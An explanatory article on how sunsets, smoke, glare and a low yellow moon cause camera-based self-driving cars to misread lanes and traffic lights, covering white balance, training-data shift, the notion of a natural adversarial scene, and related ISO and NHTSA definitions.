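# Natural Lighting and Sky Conditions That Mislead Camera-Based Self-Driving Cars

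## How a camera-based car sees, and what outdoor light does to the picture

A camera-based self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates according to what its software detects in video from cameras around the body. The cameras record the light that reaches them and emit no signal of their own, so the picture changes with the time of day, the weather and the clarity of the air, even when the road doesn't. The software usually handles these changes, but ordinary light occasionally causes errors. A car has displayed a low yellow moon as a traffic light, and crashes have followed sun glare.

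Tesla's robotaxis drive on cameras alone, while Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, also uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), according to Nebot and Berrio Perez in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Cars with these extra sensors still need cameras because lidar and radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. In *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), Zhang, Carballo and colleagues call the camera irreplaceable but also one of the sensors most vulnerable to bad weather.

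### What the sensor records

The lens focuses the scene onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. A filter over each cell passes mostly red, green or blue light (many car cameras swap some of these filters for clear ones, to gather more light). The number that comes out of a cell follows the image-formation equation:

Cₖ = Σ E(λ) × S(λ) × Qₖ(λ), summed over all wavelengths λ

Cₖ is the response of channel k, which is red, green or blue. E is the illuminant, the light falling on the scene, given as its energy at each wavelength. S is the surface reflectance, the fraction of that light that the paint, cloth or asphalt reflects. Qₖ is the channel's sensitivity, which depends on the filter and the silicon and is fixed at the factory. The cell adds up the product of E, S and Qₖ over all wavelengths and outputs a single number, Cₖ.

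Each camera pixel records the light multiplied by the surface's reflectance, and no single pixel contains enough information to separate the two. Suppose light near sunset has relative strengths of 1.0 in red, 0.6 in green and 0.3 in blue. A white lane line that reflects 80% of each color then produces responses of 0.80, 0.48 and 0.24. At noon, under neutral light, a yellow line that reflects 80% of the red, 48% of the green and 24% of the blue produces the same three numbers. The difference matters because only yellow lines separate opposing traffic on American roads.

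Traffic lights work differently because they make their own light. The lamp's emission spectrum replaces the product E × S, so a red signal sends nearly the same red to the camera at noon and at dusk. Brake lights and the sun also emit their own light. The moon only reflects sunlight, but for a car's camera it is effectively a lamp, because the lighting on the street does not affect it.

### From raw numbers to a picture

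Before capturing an image, the camera has to set its exposure, which is how long the cells collect light and how much the electronics amplify the result. *SEE* (2025), a paper on brightness adjustment, counts a picture as well exposed when its average pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. A picture can meet that target and still have areas that are too dark or too bright. A cell that receives more light than it can hold saturates, and the detail there is lost. The usual remedy is to merge several captures into one image with a wider brightness range, but Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe this as inefficient for a car that has to react in real time.

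The raw numbers then go through the image signal processor, which turns them into a finished image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the conventional order. The processor first subtracts the signal that the sensor produces in total darkness, then corrects for dead cells, then fills in the two missing colours at each cell from its neighbours. White balance and tone mapping, which matter most here, come later.

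White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own gain so that neutral surfaces look neutral. In the sunset example, the correct gains are 1 for red, 1.67 for green and 3.33 for blue, which give the white line equal parts of all three. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, describe this step as an imitation of human colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different illuminants. An automatic camera has to estimate the illuminant from the image itself, and a bad estimate leaves a colour cast. Even a good estimate shifts the colour of lamps, because the same gains usually apply to the whole frame. An amber signal with raw responses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 becomes 1.0, 0.83 and 0, which is closer to yellow.

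Tone mapping compresses the scene's wide range of brightness into the narrow range of an ordinary image file. In the conventional pipeline that *FreqAdapt* (2026) outlines, the resulting image has 8 bits per channel, or 256 levels from black to white.

Some car networks don't work from this finished image. Tesla's release notes, which appear in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements*, describe moving one network from 8-bit tone-mapped images to 10-bit "photon count" streams, which allow 1,024 levels. According to Electrek, the object detection network followed in a later update. In May 2026 Elon Musk illustrated the approach by posting a washed-out image of sun glare next to a clear one. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes the approach as feeding the networks raw photon counts.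 Raw values preserve more tonal detail, but the image-formation equation still applies to them, so light and surface arrive multiplied together. A saturated cell also holds no more detail in raw form than in a finished picture.

### From the picture to the steering wheel

The frame next goes to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants come from training on examples. If the network is an object detector, it outputs a list of objects, each with a rectangle around it (a bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian" or "traffic light", and a score for how strongly the image supports that class. Other software then tracks each object across frames to estimate its heading and speed, predicts where it will go, plans the car's path, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

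For two decades most developers built these stages as separate modules. An end-to-end system instead trains one network to go from camera images to driving actions. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this switch in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The two designs overlap. Guan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that many end-to-end systems keep maps, object representations and other intermediate steps inside the network, and that they count as end-to-end because training optimizes all of these steps for the final plan.

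The design affects how easily an error can be traced. A separate detector that classifies the moon as a traffic signal leaves a record with a box, a class and a score. When an end-to-end network makes the same error, the only sign may be that the car slows down for no visible reason, unless the network also produces outputs that a person can read.

One wrong frame rarely matters much for steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examined a lane-centring system that could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if the software badly misread the lane in one frame, the steering could turn by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, which at 45 miles per hour shifts the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. Outdoor light causes more trouble than a single bad frame because it persists. Tesla's system runs at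 about 36 frames a second, so a minute of low sun affects more than 2,000 frames in a row.

### Who is driving

How much a mistaken picture matters also depends on whether a person is watching the road. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering association SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, puts the dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person behind the wheel is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and not steering. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 3 car can still prompt the person to take over, while a Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to do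 so but can drive itself only within set areas or conditions.

The software in Tesla customers' cars is a Level 2 system despite its name, while Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. Tesla also runs robotaxis, which it said in December 2026 had covered 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the figure may include supervised driving. Waymo had passed 200 million by August. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones. An attentive driver in a Level 2 car can override its response to a phantom traffic light, but a car with no one in the driver's seat lacks that check.

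### Why the sky is blue and the low sun is not

Sunlight above the atmosphere is close to white. Air molecules scatter, or redirect, short wavelengths far more than long ones, because the strength of scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. Corfidi (2020), in *The Science of Sunsets*, puts the colours of sunlight between 0.47 micrometres (violet) and 0.64 micrometres (red). The ratio of those wavelengths, raised to the fourth power, is about 3.4, which fits Corfidi's statement that pure air scatters violet light three to four times more effectively than the longer wavelengths. The scattered light reaches the ground from every direction, so the clear sky looks blue.

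The direct beam is therefore left with less blue, and the loss grows with the length of its path, because light fades exponentially with the amount of air it crosses. In clean air, an overhead sun might keep 95% of its red light and 84% of its blue, which is roughly realistic and leaves a tint too slight to notice. When the sun is ten degrees above the horizon, the path is about 5.6 times as long, so 75% of the red and 38% of the blue remain and the disc looks yellow. At the horizon, the rays cross up to 40 times as much air, according to Atoptics' *Sunsets*. At that maximum, about 13% of the red and 0.1% of the blue survive, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Moonlight is filtered in the same way, which is why a rising moon is yellow or orange and a high one is nearly white.

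Dust and haze scatter light differently from air molecules because their particles are much larger. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (Li, You and colleagues, 2016) lists a radius of about 0.0001 micrometres for an air molecule, 0.01 to 1 for a haze particle, and 1 to 10 for a fog droplet. Particles at least as large as the wavelength of light scatter all colours about equally, so the sky turns whitish and sunsets fade to pale yellow and pink. Haze also adds light to the picture, because particles between the car and an object scatter daylight towards the lens. The paper models each pixel as the object's light times t, plus the horizon's light times (1 − t), where t falls exponentially with distance. When t is 0.2, the camera receives a fifth of the object's light plus four-fifths of the horizon's light, so the object looks faint and grey.

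Smoke absorbs light as well as scattering it, and it absorbs blue and green more than red. Sources differ on the scattering. Corfidi considers it nearly neutral across colors, while Scientific American's *Why Does Smoke Turn the Sky Orange?* (2023) says smoke scatters blue much more than red, but they agree that a deep layer removes the blue. The sky was orange-brown in New York in June 2023 and orange-red in San Francisco in September 2020. Smoke can color the sky without being at street level. Hu, in *Why does the West Coast’s sky look like literal Hell right now?*, reported that Washington State had worse surface air than San Francisco that month but a hazy, mostly blue sky, probably because much of the Californian smoke was high up.

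### Colour temperature and brightness

Colour temperature describes the colour of a light as the temperature, in kelvin (K), at which an ideal glowing body would have that colour. Redder light has a lower colour temperature, so "warm" light has a lower number than "cool" light. Direct sun at noon is about 5,500 K. Sun and sky together are about 6,500 K, the usual standard for daylight. Open shade, lit mostly by blue sky, is roughly 7,000 to 10,000 K. The last direct sunlight before sunset is between 2,000 and 3,000 K. Late in the day, a car that turns from a sunlit avenue into a shaded side street can cross most of that range in seconds.

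After sunset the light turns blue because sunlight travels a long way through the upper air, where ozone absorbs its green and yellow. Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation*, measured this in Philadelphia and at a dark rural site. In the city the light was bluest when the sun was about 6 degrees below the horizon, and by about 8 degrees artificial light, largely from sodium lamps, dominated. The standard mathematical model of daylight explained about 87% of the variation in their daytime spectra but less than 20% at night in the city, so a daylight colour temperature describes a lamplit street poorly.

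Outdoor light varies far more in brightness than in colour. Spitschan and colleagues put full sunlight at up to 100,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), moonlight at about 0.2 lux and starlight at about 0.001 lux. Midday sunlight can therefore be about 500,000 times as bright as moonlight on a road without lamps or headlights, and the camera has to adjust its exposure to compensate for nearly all of that difference.

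### Training data and distribution shift

Whether a network can handle these conditions depends heavily on its training data, the examples it learned from. For an end-to-end system, these are mostly recordings of people driving. Suppose a company trains a network on a year of video from Californian roads, nearly all of it under blue or grey skies, and the car then drives through San Francisco under the orange sky of September 2020. The lanes, cars and signals are in their usual places, but the pixel values come in combinations that were very rare in the training data. This difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift. Because of it, a good score on ordinary footage is weak evidence of how well the network will perform that day.

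Such gaps in the training data are hard to avoid. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that rare situations are sparse or absent in fleet recordings, so developers add a second stage of training on collected edge cases and simulated scenes. Collections of web photographs consist mostly of well-balanced pictures because, as Afifi and Brown observe, people tend to throw away those with strong colour casts. Guan and colleagues explain that once a trained driving model departs from what the human drivers did, it may reach positions on the road that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound.

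## What a natural adversarial scene is

A natural adversarial scene is a real, unaltered scene whose ordinary light or sky causes a vision system to make a mistake that an attentive person would not. The term is narrower than distribution shift, which describes a whole set of images and doesn't explain what went wrong on one street at one moment.

The scene is real and unaltered, meaning nobody edited the image, put a sticker on a sign or pointed a lamp at the camera. A simulated sunset doesn't count, although it may help engineers predict which real sunsets will cause trouble.

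In a natural adversarial scene, the system makes a false detection (it reports an object that is not there), makes a missed detection (it fails to report one that is), or gets a colour or class wrong. The error depends on the software as much as on the scene, so the same evening light can mislead one car and not another, and a software update can change which scenes cause errors.

A scene counts as a natural adversarial scene only if an attentive person would have read it correctly. Without this condition, the term would cover every unlit road and every bank of fog. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set out a strict version for a proposed contest in which attackers try to fool a program that tells birds from bicycles. An image counts against the program only if all the human judges agree on what it shows and the program confidently gives the other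 answer. The same rule would work for road scenes if several drivers said whether there was a traffic light ahead and only unanimous answers counted.

In a natural adversarial scene, the light or sky causes the error. This is hardest to establish because nobody can rerun a real street with only the sun moved. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the sources of perception failures into the self (the camera and the vehicle around it), the environment, and the target the system is trying to perceive. Glare involves all three when sunlight saturates the camera's image and hides another car. A practical test is to check which of the three changed. If the car handled the same junction at noon, with the same camera and similar traffic, and failed only at sunset, the light is the likely cause.

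### The photographs behind the name

The name adapts the title of *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The team wanted to build a hard test for image classifiers, programs that give a whole photograph one label, without altering any pictures. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object from sites where users label their own uploads, then ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time. They discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then allowed each confusion (a Persian cat for a lynx, say) at most 15 times and picked clear, valid images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, cut them to 8,925 with a first filter, shortlisted 1,452 and kept 80. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

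Classifiers that weren't used to filter ImageNet-A also failed on it. ResNeXt-50 scored 89% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes but 1.3% on ImageNet-A, where DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Networks made some of these errors with high confidence, and one labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern at 99.94%. Other errors seem to come from colour. A dragonfly was labelled a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. In a demonstration of colour sensitivity, a network that had answered "banana" gave the right label after the team changed the picture's colours. Changing a picture in this way is close to the test needed to find out what causes an error in a driving scene.

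The team searched for photographs that caused failures and kept only those, so the 2% doesn't measure how often networks fail in the world. ImageNet-A shows that such photographs exist and that different networks share the same weaknesses, but it can't show how often a camera encounters one. The set also covers much more than outdoor light. Many of the errors come from backgrounds, textures and odd shapes, and only a small share of the images have natural distortions such as fog.

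Scores have risen a lot since then. Hendrycks and colleagues report 28.2% for DeiT-base, a newer type of network, in the final version of their paper, from 2021. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists 50.1% for a mid-sized version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, and larger models score much higher. The same table shows that ordinary further training on the standard ImageNet photographs raised that model's accuracy on standard test images from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.6%. These models are photo classifiers, not driving systems, but a developer who measures progress mainly on ordinary footage could miss a similar loss.

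### Terms that overlap with it

Engineers already had several terms for vision failures that involve no attacker. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, lists natural adversarial examples, distributional shifts and common corruptions as separate kinds of unintended failure.

Distribution shift does not always cause errors. A car under San Francisco's orange sky might still have detected every lane correctly. Networks also make mistakes on images just like the ones they learned from, so an error does not imply a shift. A shift can also be deliberate. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that interested parties sometimes change the data to manipulate a model's output.

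A scene's rarity is only how often it occurs, which is separate from whether it misleads a car. Some misleading light is quite common, since the sun is low twice a day and drivers who commute west in the evening may face it for weeks. A total solar eclipse is very rare and may cause no errors.

Synthetic corruption is damage that a computer adds to a good photograph. The usual test set is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to standard test images, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). Synthetic damage is easy to produce and repeat, and testers can set the density of the fog. Success on these tests may not carry over to real scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues tried training on photographs whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. This method greatly improves results on synthetic corruptions,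 but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs, by only 0.13 percentage points.

In a natural adversarial scene, the camera meets its specification, and a new camera of the same model would record the same misleading picture. A sensor fault, such as a dead cell, a loose cable or a software crash, can also spoil an image, but a repair shop can fix it.

The closest official term is "triggering condition", which ISO (2022) defines in ISO 21448, an international standard on cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is faulty. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a public glossary for automated driving, gives "initiating event" as a synonym. The condition activates a "functional insufficiency", which is either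 a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency.

Low sun that hides a pedestrian from the software fits this scheme well, but the two terms differ. A triggering condition has to contribute to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to catch a driver's misuse of the system, so a phantom traffic light that appears on the display and changes nothing else would not qualify. ISO's term also includes causes unrelated to light, such as a driver switching on a highway system in a city. It involves no comparison with a person, so fog that blinds human drivers as well as cameras can be a triggering condition.

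### The American regulator's definition

A second official definition comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which is investigating whether Tesla's driving software warns drivers when camera visibility is poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, defines "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

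The footnote makes the definition depend on the car's equipment, so darkness within reach of the headlights doesn't count. The scene can still be a natural adversarial one if the lighting causes the software to miss a pedestrian there whom an attentive driver would have seen. The word "may" in the footnote matters for glare, because a shorter exposure keeps the cells around the sun from saturating but darkens everything else in the frame. The car therefore still can't correct for a strong enough sun. NHTSA apparently regards this as unsettled, since it also asks Tesla how far the "photon count" update reduces or eliminates the effects of glare.

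NHTSA's term, like ISO's, doesn't use humans as the standard for comparison. It also concerns visibility, so the moon fits it poorly. A yellow moon is a light source and the software does misclassify it, but it doesn't make anything else on the road harder to see. In its letter, NHTSA alleges a defect narrower than either definition. It alleges that the software fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, which is different from failing to see.

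### Hard cases

The yellow moon is the clearest example of a natural adversarial scene. In July 2021, a Tesla owner filmed the car displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light (AI Incident Database, *Incident 145*). The moon was real, its colour came from the air, and the owner could tell what it was.

A scene with an orange midday sky is a natural adversarial scene for a particular car if the car mistakes a white lane line for a yellow one while people on the street still see white. Otherwise, the scene is only an example of distribution shift.

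Glare that also blinds people is harder to classify. If nobody could have seen the pedestrian, the missed detection isn't an error that a person would have avoided. But an attentive driver who can't see knows it, and slows down or lowers the visor. A car that continues at full speed has failed to detect that its image is useless, which is an error the driver would not have made. Brown and colleagues made the same distinction in their contest by letting a program abstain on any hostile image without penalty. This kind of error also matches the defect that NHTSA alleges.

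In glare, whether a scene counts as adversarial can also depend on whether the attentive person watches the car's footage or sits in the driver's seat. The footage may show only a white blur, which a person can interpret no better than the software can, even when a pedestrian is clearly visible from the driver's seat. Judging by the footage isolates the network's errors, which suits a computer vision lab. For a car, the driver's seat is the fairer standard because the manufacturer chose the camera too.

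A scene doesn't count as naturally adversarial if dirt on the lens is enough to block the view, because the cause is then on the car and can be wiped off. Mixed cases are common, though. A thin film on the glass may do no harm at noon but scatter light across the whole picture when the sun is low, so the problem takes both the film and the sun. ISO mentions that the optical properties of the windshield can matter when evaluating a camera, which suggests treating ordinary grime as part of normal use. By that reasoning, the scene counts if most cars carry such a film, though the cutoff is a judgment call.

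A billboard that shows a traffic light is innocent, real and obvious to any driver. It would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' broader category, and it could be a triggering condition, but the printed image causes the error, not the lighting. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) mention pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs as a similar hazard that self-driving cars have to handle.

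Flashing emergency lights are a borderline case. Like the sun, they can saturate a camera and tint a whole street, and crews use them to attract attention, not to deceive a car. However, they are not ambient light or sky, and they mark a vehicle that the car has to detect. It seems best to exclude them from the category, though they will probably cause some of the same image-processing problems.

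The last case is an attacker who exploits a natural scene without altering it. Suppose someone notices that a certain model of car misses pedestrians at one crossing when the sun is low, and lures a victim there at the right minute. The scene meets every condition of the definition, but this is also a deliberate attack, because someone chose the input to make the software err. Gilmer and colleagues call the abstract version a "test set attack", in which the adversary changes nothing and relies on the system's ordinary mistakes. The two categories can overlap because a natural adversarial scene is defined by the scene and its effect on the software, and an attack by what a person did.

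### Whether "adversarial" needs an adversary

Some researchers would object to the whole phrase on the ground that sunsets attack nobody. Gilmer and colleagues provide the materials for that argument, although their own target was different (papers that defend against tiny changes to pixels without naming a realistic attacker). It runs as follows:

1. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err.
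2. What makes an input adversarial is therefore that an adversary supplied it, and nothing in the image can do so by itself.
3. The sun, the moon and wildfire smoke have no intentions.
4. So a scene that they alone produce is not adversarial, however badly a car handles it.

Premise 1 is a definition by Ian Goodfellow and others that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, and premise 2 is Gilmer and colleagues' own interpretation of it. Other work uses similar or narrower terms. In *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the attacker modifies or crafts an input before sending it to the classifier. The concept comes from a game between two players, and analysing that game requires stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and options, none of which a sunset has.

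The reply is that the first two premises are wrong, even though the sun has no intentions. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that much of this research grew out of a finding with no security motive, that small changes to an image can cause large mistakes. On this account, researchers were studying a strange kind of error from the start and considered attackers only later. A commuter who reaches the crossing a minute after the person who waited for sunset presents the car with practically the same image, and the software makes the same mistake. We learn nothing about the network by calling only one of these frames adversarial. Brown and colleagues add a practical reason for studying accidents and attacks together: a model that never made confident mistakes would be safe from both.

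The reply is convincing about the error, but it overlooks a useful difference between daylight and an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a procedure that ignores the defender's model always produces the same distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. This is true of daylight, which doesn't adapt to a software update, whereas a determined attacker may look for the next weakness. The original phrase also implied a kind of adversary, because Hendrycks and colleagues searched for pictures that a particular network would misclassify. Nobody searched for the moon that the Tesla displayed as a traffic light. Applied to a road, "adversarial" therefore has the weaker sense that the scene has the same effect as a hostile choice would have had.

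Those who use the phrase seem to have settled on this weaker sense. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify natural adversarial examples as unintended failures, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) does the same. Oddly, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the paper by Gilmer and colleagues as the source for their entry.

### Who investigates, and which tests apply

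The classification matters more after a crash. ISO assigns hazardous events caused by electronic faults to the ISO 26262 series, those caused by weather and the limits of perception mainly to ISO 21448, and those caused by attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. A carmaker will therefore give the case to its safety engineers if it thinks the sun was the cause, but will call its security staff and perhaps the police if it suspects an attack. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is treating poor handling of glare, fog and dust as a possible vehicle defect, so the manufacturer has to explain it.

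The tests differ as well. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards group ASAM, says ISO 21448 requires proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that further unsafe ones are unlikely enough. Such a test depends on how often a condition occurs. Suppose a car misreads one traffic light only when the sun is directly behind it, for ten minutes on each of 20 evenings a year. That is 200 minutes, or about 0.04% of the year, so an engineer who samples driving hours at random will probably never see it. An attacker, however, can work out in advance when it will happen. Testing against an attacker therefore requires a worst-case search, which looks for the most harmful condition within a permitted set, however rarely it occurs.

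Worst-case search can also be useful for natural light if someone specifies which conditions to search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that even a defence with no security purpose needs a stated threat model, because otherwise no experiment could disprove its claims. For example, "handles low sun" is too vague to test, but an experiment could disprove "detects a pedestrian at 50 metres with the sun between 2 and 10 degrees above the horizon and a clean windshield". A car that passes this test is better protected at a crossing in low sun, whether or not an attacker is involved.

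## Coloured light: sunsets, smoke and dust

Under coloured light, a camera's white balance can estimate the light's colour incorrectly, or estimate it correctly and still distort the colours of traffic signals.

### Estimating the colour of the light

White balance replaces each raw value Cₖ with a corrected one:

Cₖ′ = gₖ × Cₖ, where gₖ = L(red) / Lₖ

L is the camera's estimate of the illuminant in each channel, and gₖ is the gain for channel k, scaled here so that red keeps its value. For the sunset light in the earlier example, (1, 0.6, 0.3) in red, green and blue, the gains are again 1, 1.67 and 3.33. Finding L is the hard part. Afifi (2021), in *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing*, calls this problem fundamentally under-constrained because infinitely many combinations of scene and colour cast could have produced the same picture.

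The camera therefore needs an assumption about the scene. The classic grey-world assumption is that the surfaces in view average to grey. Any tint in the average of the image must then come from the light, so Lₖ is the mean of channel k over the whole frame. This works tolerably well for a street full of unrelated colours.

Grey-world white balance, which scales the colour channels so that the frame averages to grey, fails when one strong colour fills much of the picture, as a sunset sky can. Suppose (the values are illustrative) that a car drives west with orange sky at (1, 0.6, 0.3) in the top half of the frame. The sun is behind buildings, so the rest of the sky lights the street, and the asphalt in the bottom half is a neutral (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The frame averages (0.65, 0.45, 0.3), which gives red, green and blue gains of 1, 1.44 and 2.17. The sky fades to a pale peach, and the asphalt,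 which needed no correction, becomes clearly blue at (0.3, 0.43, 0.65). White lane lines turn blue in the same proportion, while a yellow line goes from 1 : 0.6 : 0.3 to 1 : 0.87 : 0.65 and loses half its saturation.

Other simple rules have the same weakness. The white-patch rule takes the highest value in each channel as the colour of the light, assuming that something in view is white. If the sky is the brightest thing in the frame, the rule uses the sky's colour and tints the street even bluer. The "shades of grey" rule lies between grey-world and white-patch. It raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the grey-world rule, and as p grows without limit it becomes the white-patch rule. Its inventors got their best results at p = 6. Afifi cites experiments in which several of these rules consistently failed on certain kinds of image,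 so switching between them may not help with a difficult scene.

Smoke differs from a sunset because, when it covers the whole sky, the orange sky is the light source for the road. The grey-world estimate may then be roughly right, but the correction is large. Multiplying the blue channel by 3.33 also multiplies its noise, and some processors don't allow so large a gain. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), an image processor tuned for object detection, keeps every gain between about 0.61 and 1.65. The largest ratio between two gains is therefore about 2.7, so light of (1, 0.6, 0.3), which needs a ratio of 3.33, would keep some of its orange.

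Many newer estimators are trained models. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (Afifi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for phones, with only about 5,000 parameters. Its inputs include the picture's colours, the camera's exposure settings and how close the time is to dawn, sunrise, noon, sunset, dusk and midnight at that location. Time and place narrow down the plausible light colours, because noon light and sunset light cover different ranges of colour temperature. A car could supply the same information. At noon on a day of heavy smoke, though, the time input could bias the estimate towards ordinary daylight when the actual light is a very different colour.

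A camera designed for photography may also leave a colour cast on purpose. Afifi and colleagues photographed each of 3,224 scenes with a colour chart to measure the true illuminant, then had the photographer choose the white balance that looked most natural. Twenty participants compared images corrected each way and preferred the photographer's choice in 72% of trials. Human eyes adapt only partly to coloured light, so a fully neutral sunset looks wrong to people. A car's camera doesn't need to make sunsets attractive, but full neutrality isn't obviously the right target for it either.

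Road scenes contain objects of known colour, which most photographs lack. *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) describes a traffic-sign classifier that estimates the colour of the light from the white areas of signs instead of assuming that the scene averages to grey. White areas that appear orange in the image indicate orange light. The method needs a sign in view, and the light on the sign has to match the light on the road.

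According to *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026), observers keep surface colours largely stable while judging the colour of the illuminant poorly, so human colour constancy may not involve an explicit estimate of the light. One possible explanation is that people compare surfaces with each other. A driver might see that a lane line is no yellower than the kerb beside it, which remains true under an orange sky. A camera that applies three colour gains to the whole frame makes no such comparison, although a network that processes the image afterwards can learn to.

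### When the correction distorts a lamp

White balance also shifts the colour of traffic signals, although they emit their own light. The effect is easiest to see in hue, the position of a colour on a circle with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. When red is the strongest channel and blue the weakest,

hue = 60 × (G − B) / (R − B)

The table uses illustrative raw values for a low moon and two signal lamps, with the gains from the start of this section (1, 1.67 and 3.33). The green lamp has a different strongest channel, so its hue comes from the version of the formula for that channel.

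| Light source | Raw red, green, blue | Hue | After white balance | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low moon | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | 26° | 1, 1, 1 | none (neutral) |
| Amber lamp | 1, 0.5, 0.02 | 29° | 1, 0.83, 0.07 | 49° |
| Green lamp | 0.1, 1, 0.7 | 160° | 0.1, 1.67, 2.33 | 198° |

Before the correction, the moon and the amber lamp are only 3 degrees apart in hue, too close for a colour rule to separate reliably. A Tesla has displayed such a moon as a yellow light. The correction turns the moon white, as intended, but it also shifts the amber lamp 20 degrees towards yellow and the green lamp past cyan towards blue. Correcting the scene more accurately can therefore distort the lamps' colours. Leaving the picture uncorrected keeps those colours accurate but leaves every white surface orange.

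How much this matters depends on how the software decides what colour a light is. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that uses fixed colour thresholds to label the traffic lights in a large set of Waymo's public driving video. The program takes the pixels inside the outline of each traffic light, keeps the bright ones, and reports a colour if at least 10 pixels, and at least 0.5% of the total, fall within that colour's range. In degrees of hue, red runs from 320 through 0 to 50, yellow from 40 to 100, and green from 100 to 190.

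The hue ranges for red and yellow overlap between 40 and 50 degrees, and amber lamps tend to fall near this overlap. The hues in the table come from raw values. The standard tone curve for image files raises the amber lamp's hue to about 41 degrees without the sunset correction and about 54 with it. The lamp would therefore fall in the overlap at noon, when the gains are close to 1, and clearly in the yellow range at sunset. The distortion helps in this case, but a camera that overestimates how blue the light is would push amber into the red range.

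The program agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 traffic lights, and it recognised red and green well. Yellow was the weak point, and Bao and colleagues tried looser settings on 5,300 of the lights:

| Setting | Agreement with people | Share of yellow lights found | Share of "yellow" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 98.28% | 42% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 97.02% | 69% | 41% |
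| Relaxed | 73.47% | 87% | 6% |

The relaxed setting found twice as many of the yellow lights, but about 94% of the lights it classified as yellow were something else, mostly red lights. For a car, mistaking a red light for a yellow one is the more dangerous error. The team kept the strict setting and had people label the yellow lights.

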